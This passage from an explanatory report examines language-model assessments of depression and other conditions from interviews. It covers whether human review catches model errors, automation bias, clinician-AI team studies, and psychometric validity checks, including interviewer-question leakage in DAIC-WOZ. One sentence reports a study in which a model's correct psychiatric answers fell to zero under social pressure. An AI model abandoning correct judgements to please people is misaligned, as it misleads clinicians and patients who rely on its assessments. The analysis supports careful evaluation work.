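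Using the score as one input is the natural choice for clinics, but it works only if the human is qualified to interpret the score. A recruiter generally isn't qualified to interpret one for PTSD. Stade and colleagues point out that checking a model's suggestions may take so long that the model saves therapists no time. If therapists skip the checking, patients may receive suggestions that nobody has adapted to them.

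Critics often judge automation unfairly by comparing the model with a careful clinician who has an hour to spare. Many people with depression will never see such a clinician, and those who do see a clinician may still get a poor judgement.

In a hypothetical district with no clinician, 100 of 1,000 adults are depressed, and without a test nobody identifies any of them. With a test as accurate as the one in the hiring example, 75 of them learn that they may be ill, but 180 others get false alarms. If the next step is a free self-help course or a call from a trained volunteer, the test is probably worth using. If the next step is a prescription for antidepressants, the harm to the 180 is much greater, and if there is no next step, the test achieves very little.

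Refusing the test out of respect for these 75 people would leave them with no decision, human or otherwise, and their illness would go untreated.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws in human judgement do not mean that machines must be an improvement. This is a serious objection to automated sentencing, but a much weaker one to an automated offer of help.

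One possible rule is to let a machine offer something but never refuse it. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns humanitarian aid, applies a similar rule to its own system, which can put people in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". However, a long queue can amount to a rejection. If a clinic has time for only 50 of the 255 people with flags, the model has in effect turned away everyone after the 50th. Someone therefore needs to set a maximum wait and check who keeps ending up at the back.

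Humans could also supervise automated decisions without making each one. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed, and proposes human involvement before, after and above the loop. For a depression test, this could mean that clinicians decide in advance what a result can lead to, hear complaints afterwards, and monitor error rates with the power to stop the program.

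A shortage of people to make decisions is a weak argument for employers to rely on. A company with 1,000 applicants can choose how many recruiters to hire, while a district without a clinician has nobody to ask. The company's applicants also didn't come to it for a diagnosis.

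## Does human review catch the model's errors?

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question and overrule the model's output, before or after it takes effect. The term "human in the loop" can describe a psychologist who interviews the person being assessed and glances at the model's score, or a clerk who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. There are at least four ways to arrange oversight, and they catch different errors.

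### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with the model's score as advice | Errors in either direction, including ones the transcript can't reveal | Errors that sound plausible once the advice is on the screen |
| A human approves each output before it takes effect | Outputs that look odd or contradict the file | Plausible errors, above all when approval is quick |
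| A human checks a sample afterwards | Faults that recur often | Rare faults, and harm already done |
| A human hears appeals | Errors that the person notices and can explain | Missed illness, and people who never learn of the score |

Reviewers who read only a small random sample of a model's outputs can easily miss a recurring error. Suppose a model mistakes the effects of shift work for insomnia in 2% of its outputs. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs at random has only a 64% chance of seeing this mistake at least once, and a single case wouldn't show that the mistake recurs.

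Appeals mostly reveal false positives. Someone the model wrongly calls depressed may well complain, but a depressed person it has cleared probably won't, having just heard that they are fine. A clinic that judged its model by the number of successful appeals could therefore overlook most of the cases the model missed.

### When review raises accuracy

Suppose that the model is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share d of its correct outputs. Then

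accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy after review is the share of outputs that were correct and stayed correct, plus the share that were wrong and the reviewer corrected. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs, accuracy rises to 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84. If the reviewer wrongly changes 15% of them, accuracy falls to 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76. The reviewer corrects the same number of errors in both cases, so a clinic that counts only corrected errors can't tell whether review raises or lowers accuracy.

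Review raises accuracy only if

c / d > a / (1 − a)

If a model is right 80% of the time, review improves accuracy only when the share of errors the reviewer corrects is more than four times the share of correct answers they change to wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the first share must be more than 19 times the second. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as models improve.

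A reviewer who approves every output does not change the accuracy. Suppose instead that a reviewer ignores the model, answers each yes-or-no question alone and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is. This reviewer corrects 70% of the model's errors (c = 0.70) and overturns 30% of its correct answers (d = 0.30), so the final accuracy is 70% however good the model is. To do better than both the model and their own unaided judgement, reviewers need to have some idea which outputs are wrong.

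The formula also counts all errors equally. Of 555 people, the imaginary depression screen described earlier flagged 54 who were depressed and 71 who weren't. If a reviewer cleared 40 of the false alarms and 15 of the real cases, accuracy would rise from 82% to 87%, but sensitivity would fall from 67% to 48%. In suicide-risk triage, the loss of sensitivity would probably outweigh the gain in accuracy, so a clinic should work out the effect of review separately for people with and without the condition.

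The value of c depends partly on whether the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as the deciding condition, because a second reader who fails on the same cases for the same reasons adds no safety. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 made 84 errors in 300 symptom ratings of simulated psychiatric interviews. Of these, 30 were on ratings that more than 70% of the clinicians also got wrong, and 23 were on ratings that fewer than 30% got wrong. An ordinary clinician reviewing the ratings would probably catch many of the 23 but few of the 30.

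The researchers also simulated using the model to settle disagreements between two clinicians. Picking one of the two ratings at random was right 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the interview. Using GPT-5.1's rating instead raised accuracy by 11 to 27 percentage points, and using a board-certified psychiatrist's raised it by 18 to 22. Nobody saw the model's rating, so the simulation can't show how clinicians would have reacted to it.

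### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' informal judgement with predictions from a statistical formula. After a later correction to one of the studies, the formula had done as well or better in all of them, even though many of the formulas could have been much better. The clinicians always had the information used in the formula, and in several studies they had more.

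The meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of many studies and found that mechanical methods were generally equal or superior to clinicians, whatever the task and however experienced the clinicians were. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which gives some reason to doubt that a human reader will correct the errors in an interview assessment.

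These results are weaker evidence about language models than they appear to be. The formulas gave fixed weights to facts already recorded. A language model that scores a transcript is closer to making an informal judgement, and a different prompt can change its score. The regression methods that some of the personality researchers used are closer to the formulas Meehl had in mind.

Meehl allowed exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often. Ruth's sister moving in with her is a valid one, though it isn't in the transcript. Later work in this tradition suggests that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. If so, the clinician's time may be better spent interviewing Ruth than adjusting her score.

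### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

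| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI |
| Combination compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average it would have been better still to use whichever of the two was stronger alone. (In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the results allowed this second comparison.)

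The 2024 analysis also found that combining a human with an AI outperformed either alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Humans had the final say in more than 95% of these systems.

One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. A trained clinician who has met Ruth may be like the people identifying birds, while someone with no clinical training who reads her transcript may be more like the people judging hotel reviews.

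Results varied widely between experiments, many of which used tasks and participants far removed from a clinic. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 version, and the researchers made only small checks. But studies in medicine have found similar results. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial with 50 physicians, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their performance, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources.

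In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The help changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of readings and made the pathologists less accurate in only 0.6%, raising their overall accuracy from about 83% to 91%. But the AI's answer was wrong in just 120 readings, or 2.3%, so even with this improvement the pathologists seem to have done worse than they would have by always accepting its answer.

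Such a result can count for or against human review, depending on the alternative. If a clinician has to decide anyway, for the moral reasons discussed in the previous section or because no one else can examine the patient, the fair comparison is with an unaided clinician, and the AI usually helps. A clinic that already runs a model and is considering adding an approver needs a comparison with the model alone, and there the approver may well do harm.

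### Automation bias in mental health care

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. The review is written for psychologists, but its clearest demonstration of the bias is a trial of physicians. There are few experiments on automation bias in psychology and psychiatry, and nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians correct a language model's assessment of a real patient's interview.

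The largest experiment in psychiatry concerns treatment. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 American clinicians, 195 of whom worked in psychiatry, descriptions of depressed patients and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Some descriptions came with a recommendation that the researchers had written themselves but presented as a machine-learning model's. They wrote one wrong recommendation for every two right ones. Five experts had scored each drug 0, 0.5 or 1 for each patient.

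| Advice shown | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with the patient features supposedly behind it | 0.262 |

Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, about the same as without it. They ignored most of the good advice and were still misled by some of the bad. The scores were low partly because several drugs are often reasonable, which makes the task hard. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model.

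Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians judged four real cases, two with the software and two without. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. The published percentages imply that these figures come from only six decisions by fully trained clinicians and four by trainees, so they suggest a risk for trainees but are too few to measure it well. Clinicians' confidence was high whether or not the software was right.

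Clinicians can also ignore a model's warnings. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) studied 596 neurology visits by patients for whom a statistical model had estimated a raised risk of a suicide attempt. When the warning popped up on the screen, clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits. When it appeared only as a notice in the patient's summary, they did so in 4%, although both groups formally had the same human oversight. No suicidal episodes appeared in either group's records in the next 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the extra assessments protected anyone.

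Distrust doesn't help either if it applies equally to good and bad outputs. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated clinical-note summaries that supposedly came from either an AI or a colleague. They gave the "AI" summaries lower ratings whether or not the content was correct. A reviewer who acted on this attitude would catch more errors but also reject more good work, so c and d would both rise.

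### Clinicians who use language models

Other branches of medicine have tested language models more directly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had planted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Those in the group with planted mistakes reasoned significantly worse, despite their training.

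Wrong suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a tool that is rarely wrong, though radiologists might also check such a tool less.

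*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in routine care in which a chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist. A program did little better than guessing when it tried to identify which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's help. These doctors therefore don't seem to have simply copied the chatbot's assessment, which gives some grounds for optimism. However, they may have either checked it carefully or paid it little attention, and the similarity of the notes doesn't show which.

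### Do written reasons help or persuade?

A language model can give reasons for every score, but reading them may make a reviewer more likely to accept wrong scores as well as correct ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. The model gave references with its answers, and the physicians rated whether each one supported the answer. Physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time when they saw a supporting reference, compared with 34% when they did not. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they saw a supporting reference, compared with 92% when they did not.

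A supporting reference therefore made advice more persuasive, whether the advice was right or wrong. This may be partly because physicians who already found an answer convincing were more willing to say that its source supported it. But the antidepressant experiment had a similar result, with wrong advice doing the most damage when it came with an easily understood list of the patient's features.

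Other results are less negative, though not encouraging. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model made no significant difference to how accurately people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, or to how much they relied on the AI. Explanations made no difference in the 2024 meta-analysis either. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more when the AI explained its answers, but they measured that gain against people working alone. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people will raise their average accuracy and still make the AI's errors harder to catch.

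When a model assesses an interview, the most useful reason it can give is probably one that the reviewer can check quickly, such as a quotation with the time at which the patient said it. But a reviewer who reads only the quotations can't see what the model overlooked or which subjects never came up. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared intake forms with the interviews behind them. Both clinicians and the language model sometimes recorded that a patient did not have a problem when the subject had never come up, and the model did so 2.5 times as often. Nearly all of these guesses were correct, but a reviewer needs the transcript to tell whether a "no" on the form is a patient's denial or a guess.

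### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also lose skill as they use the tool. Medical Economics mentions that researchers have documented this among endoscopists who worked with AI. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy argues that psychologists learn by struggling with a difficult case and revising their view, so having a model write the formulation may weaken their reasoning while their reports still look fine. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements.

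People can also adopt a model's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which volunteers classified images with biased advice and remained biased when they later worked without it. In a clinic, a psychologist who had spent a year approving a model's scores might start to misread a busy life as withdrawal, as the model does. She would then agree with the model more often, and a manager might take this as a sign that both were doing well.

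Trainees are most at risk, because they may never learn to assess patients unaided. A clinic could have everyone assess some interviews without the model each month and compare the results over time. This would be somewhat less efficient, but a reviewer who can no longer assess a patient without the model is a poor safeguard against its errors.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that all three approaches assume reviewers can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do, so they accept bad recommendations and also overrule good ones. American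 judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also argues that requiring review that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the reoffending score, provided they exercised their own discretion. It upheld the sentence before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to have a score that can't change a sentence, and the court's worries about accuracy still apply if it can.

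The reviewer also becomes a convenient person to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A psychologist who approves 60 scores a day and misses one suicidal patient could be blamed in the same way.

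Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and older software, not models that can quote the sentence behind a judgement. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. And people with AI help usually do better than people without it, so a rule that requires human review can still improve on the old system of people judging alone.

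Another answer is that even a model that has passed institutional approval will be wrong about some people, who need somebody to correct its mistakes. Green's proposal doesn't rule out such a reviewer, but he objects to assuming that the reviewer will succeed. That assumption is common. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working.

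### What working oversight requires

| Requirement | Why it matters | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement before the model's answer appears | The reviewer has a view of their own to compare | Some experiments found improvement |
| Access to the recording | The reviewer can find what the model missed or made up | Apparently no direct test |
| Enough time | Checking takes longer than approving | Apparently no direct test for interviews |
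| Training | Reviewers learn the tool's typical errors | Reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it |
| Authority to overrule without penalty | Disagreement is pointless or risky otherwise | Authority alone isn't enough; penalties seem untested |
| A log of disagreements | The clinic can see who was right | Some agencies record overrides, with little evaluation |
| Planted errors | The clinic can measure how many the reviewer catches | Researchers use them, but routine use seems untested |

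Green cites two studies in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision of their own. Forcing people to stop and think does not always help, however. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. The model should also judge the case without seeing the clinician's opinion, because otherwise its agreement may be very weak evidence that the clinician is right. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* reports that a language model's correct answers on a psychiatric task fell to zero under social pressure.

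It is easy to overlook how long human review takes. The Kent State transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words, which takes about 12 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A psychologist who reviews 30 of them properly would need about six hours just for the reading. A clinic that allows two minutes for each transcript is in effect asking the reviewer to check the model's summary instead.

Training should probably focus on the tool's errors rather than on AI in general. The physicians who had taken the 20-hour course still followed planted mistakes. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning felt more confident but made slightly worse choices.

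Officials may seldom use their authority to overrule an algorithm if doing so is a nuisance. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override but ask for nothing when the official agrees with the algorithm. This produces a useful record, but it also makes agreeing easier than overruling. Also asking for a short reason in a random sample of agreements would reduce the difference in effort.

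A log is most informative if it includes the reviewer's first judgement, made before seeing the model's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by who was right at first and whether the person then switched. Someone who was right may keep their view or give it up for the model's wrong advice, and someone who was wrong may accept the model's correct advice or keep their mistake. When the first judgement agrees with the model's, the case doesn't show whether the person relied on the model. A clinic that records only final decisions will therefore count many coincidental agreements as successful review.

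Planted errors give the most direct measure of c. The clinic inserts outputs it knows are wrong and counts how many the reviewer corrects, making sure none reaches a patient's file. If the reviewer catches 12 of 30, the estimate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 58%, so a handful of tests isn't enough. To estimate d, the clinic also needs outputs it knows are correct, such as those confirmed by a structured interview.

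If the results show approval lowers accuracy, the clinic shouldn't keep it for appearance's sake. It could have the same psychologists talk directly to the people the model flags, and to a random sample of those it doesn't. They would then collect new information instead of guessing from a transcript.

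## How should such assessments be evaluated?

Before a clinic can plan a useful review of a model's scores, it has to know what they measure, and accuracy figures alone don't show this. A model's scores may agree with a depression questionnaire because the model detects depression, because it detects unhappiness of any kind, or because the interviewer's questions reveal the answer. Psychologists faced this problem with their own tests long before language models existed, and their methods carry over fairly well.

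### What measurement theory demands

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, describes how to evaluate tests of constructs. A construct is a quality, such as depression or extraversion, that nobody can observe directly. An engineer can check a new thermometer against a better one, but no perfect measure of depression exists. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the score against a theory instead. If depression disturbs sleep and differs from anxiety, a depression score should rise with insomnia and agree more closely with other measures of depression than with measures of anxiety. Construct validity depends on a network of such predictions, so no single correlation can establish it.

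The validity theorist Michael Kane stressed that evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score, not the test itself. A model could be good enough to compare average depression in two groups of 500 people and still be useless for judging one job applicant.

| Demand | Check on a language model |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Score the same interviews with repeated runs, reworded prompts and other model versions |
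| Agreement with other measures of the same quality | Compare the score with a structured clinical interview as well as a questionnaire |
| Separation from different qualities | Compare it with measures of anxiety, PTSD and general distress |
| Prediction of later outcomes | See whether it predicts relapse, for example, better than existing records do |
| Equal meaning across groups | See whether equally ill people get the same score whatever their sex, age or dialect |

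A score should mean the same thing for men and women, but the two groups' average scores don't have to be equal. If the women in a sample are more depressed than the men, a good model should give them higher scores on average. It is a problem if a man and a woman with equally severe depression get different scores. A questionnaire can't fully settle whether this happens, since men and women may also fill it in differently, so the check needs clinical interviews too.

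*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking reliability by making small changes to the prompt and seeing whether the model responds to relevant information or to superficial features of the wording. Older tests hardly needed this kind of check.

### One interview, 880 raters

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, ran this check with 880 "raters". Each combined one of 11 open-weight models with one of five wordings of the task, one of two versions of the transcript (with or without the interviewer) and one of eight ways of obtaining and scoring the answers. Every rater scored the 189 interviews in DAIC-WOZ, where the animated character Ellie asks the questions. A total of 10 or more on the PHQ-8 depression scale counted as a positive screen.

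No participant got the same verdict from all 880 raters. One person who had reported only mild symptoms (a questionnaire score of 5) screened positive with half of them. Many of the raters performed poorly, so Lin also analyzed the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70 separately. Two of these, picked at random, disagreed on 40% of the participants on average. Even among 44 raters with conventional prompts and scoring, the figure was 31%.

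With a good instrument, most of the variation in scores comes from differences between the people it measures. Here stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5% of the variation, and the choice of model for 30%.

Models with similar AUCs can make very different errors, because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks people. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81 and Mistral 7B had one of 0.80. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

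Seemingly trivial choices also changed the results. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of participants who were flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. Running one model as a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions.

Developers often report internal consistency, which is high when a model's ratings of the separate symptoms correlate with each other. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, had a high median of 0.91 for these raters but was practically unrelated to accuracy across raters (a correlation of 0.02 with the AUC). A model can form one general impression of a person and rate all eight symptoms to match it, whether or not the impression is right. Agreement between differently worded prompts was a much better sign of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.71.

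A clinic can fix part of the problem by resetting the threshold at which each rater flags people. In Lin's simulations, 40 questionnaire results were enough to make each rater flag about the right share. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove, because moving a threshold changes how many people a model flags but not the order in which it ranks them.

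These results probably exaggerate the problem for the best current models. Lin's largest model had 21 billion parameters, and none of the models could write out reasoning before answering. Some prompts also changed the task, for example by telling the model to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent. Larger models ranked people better, though the share they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points across set-ups. No clinicians rated the transcripts, and human raters might also have disagreed a good deal.

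### When a depression score measures distress

Suppose a company sells a "depression score" and a clinic compares it with three questionnaires. The correlations below are invented.

| | Depression | Anxiety | General distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's score | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Depression questionnaire | 1 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

If the company reported only the 0.52, the score would look good. But it correlates almost as well with anxiety, and better still with general distress. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures go together among people with the same level of a third. With M for the company's score, D for depression and G for general distress,

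r(M, D given G) = (r_MD − r_MG × r_DG) / √[(1 − r_MG²)(1 − r_DG²)]

= (0.52 − 0.62 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.80²)] ≈ 0.05

Among equally distressed people, the score barely helps to tell who is more depressed, so the company has in effect built a distress score. A clinic might still use it to find people who need a conversation, but not to choose between treatments for depression and anxiety.

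Distress is part of depression, so controlling for it removes some of what the clinic wants to measure. For this reason, it is also worth testing the model on people who have one condition without the other, such as patients with severe anxiety who are not depressed.

In the World Trade Center study, the model's PTSD scores held up fairly well when the researchers controlled for negative emotions. Lin found less separation between depression and PTSD. Only 4% of the raters correlated significantly more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with a PTSD questionnaire. However, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this group, so even an excellent depression score would have had trouble passing this test. A more telling result is that, among people below the depression threshold, those with more PTSD symptoms were flagged more often than their depression scores predicted. Talkative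 people were also flagged more often.

Low correlations between different traits are reassuring only if measures of the same trait agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two programs that build psychological profiles from text. Their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06, and scores for different traits were about as weakly related. The paper takes the weak correlations between different traits to mean that neither program confuses one trait with another, but two sets of random numbers would give much the same result.

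### When the reference label is unreliable

As with the short personality questionnaires discussed earlier, random error in the reference label lowers its correlation with a model's scores. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It uses the questionnaire's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people:

corrected r = observed r / √reliability

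Suppose a model's personality scores correlate at 0.30 with a short questionnaire whose reliability is 0.60. Then

0.30 / √0.60 ≈ 0.39

So the model's scores would correlate at about 0.39 with a version of the questionnaire that had no random error. The model is still weak, though its scores would account for 15% of the variation in the trait instead of the 9% that the uncorrected figure implies.

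The correction is only as accurate as the reliability figure. With a reliability of 0.80 the corrected correlation would be 0.34, and with 0.50 it would be 0.42, so a company can make its product look better by assuming a lower reliability for the questionnaire. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the items or ratings at random into two halves and comparing them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this with human ratings of chatbots' behaviour and reports corrected correlations.

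One can also correct for random error in the model's own scores. If their reliability were 0.80, this would raise the estimate to 0.43. That figure may interest a researcher, but it would mislead a clinic, which has to use the scores with their errors.

Spearman's formula does not correct for systematic error. If someone plays down their drinking both in the interview and on the form, the model's estimate and the questionnaire score will agree, but both will be too low.

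The label can also change when a chatbot asks the questions. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, point out that researchers tested the PHQ-9 with fixed wording, order and answer options. A chatbot that paraphrases the questions or works them into a conversation may get different answers, so the usual cut-offs may not apply. Researchers would need to compare the two formats to find out.

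### Models that read the interviewer

A model's output can also match a good label for a bad reason. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, noticed that systems tended to get better results when they were given Ellie's questions as well as the participants' answers. Some of the developers had attributed this to useful context in the questions, but Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the questions revealed the diagnosis.

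To find out, they trained two kinds of model twice, once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. One was a Longformer, a language model built for long documents. The other was a graph network, which learns how strongly each word is associated with depression. They trained the models on 107 interviews and tested them on another 35.

They measured success with the F1 score. For one group, such as the depressed participants,

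F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are again the correct identifications, false alarms and missed cases. The macro-F1 is the average of this score for the depressed and the non-depressed participants. Always answering "not depressed" would have given a macro-F1 of about 0.40 on the 35 test interviews.

The Longformer scored 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's, while the graph network scored 0.85 and 0.88. Both models could thus identify depressed people from Ellie's words alone. Classifying a participant as depressed only when both versions of the graph network did so raised the score to 0.90, the highest text-only result on this collection at the time.

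Ellie has a fixed stock of 191 remarks and questions, and the operator chooses among them according to what the participant says. Ellie asks many participants "have you been diagnosed with depression", so that question doesn't distinguish those who are depressed from those who aren't. But if a participant says yes, Ellie then asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now". A model can learn to associate these follow-up questions with depression.

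Burdisso and colleagues checked this by plotting where the predictive words occurred. The participants' were scattered throughout the interview, while Ellie's were concentrated in a narrow band after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's words did as well as one trained on all of them (0.84), but one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

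In March 2026, *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, by several of the same researchers, extended the test to two more collections. E-DAIC is a larger version of DAIC-WOZ that includes interviews by a fully automatic Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Collection and model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
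|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set, Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set, graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set, Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set, graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC development set, Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC development set, graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
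| E-DAIC test set, Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The Italian result is the most striking, because the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The revealing questions concerned family, work and how the person had spent the past week. But the researchers had no ready-made transcripts, so they cut the recordings into turns and transcribed them automatically. They warn that errors in this process may have affected the comparison. If some of a participant's words ended up in the interviewer's transcript, for example, the interviewer-only model would have had an unfair advantage.

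The results for DAIC-WOZ are less clear than the 2024 paper suggested. On the same 35 development interviews, the Longformer's advantage from reading the words of Ellie, the interviewer, shrank from 12 points to 2. On the 47 test interviews, it did much better with the participants' words than with Ellie's. The evidence shows that models can exploit the interviewer's words, but not that every model does so to the same extent.

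A past diagnosis can be good evidence of depression, but the clinician already knows about it because the patient has just mentioned it. A screening tool is supposed to find people whom nobody has diagnosed, and they would never hear the question about therapy. The tool may also fail in a clinic that uses different questions.

Deleting the interviewer's words is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough, because an answer such as "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" reveals the question before it. A stricter test would remove the whole exchange about past treatment and measure how much accuracy remains.

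General models that answer from a prompt are less exposed to this problem, because nobody has trained them on the labels. When Lin's models read only Ellie's words, their median AUC was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What this does to published scores

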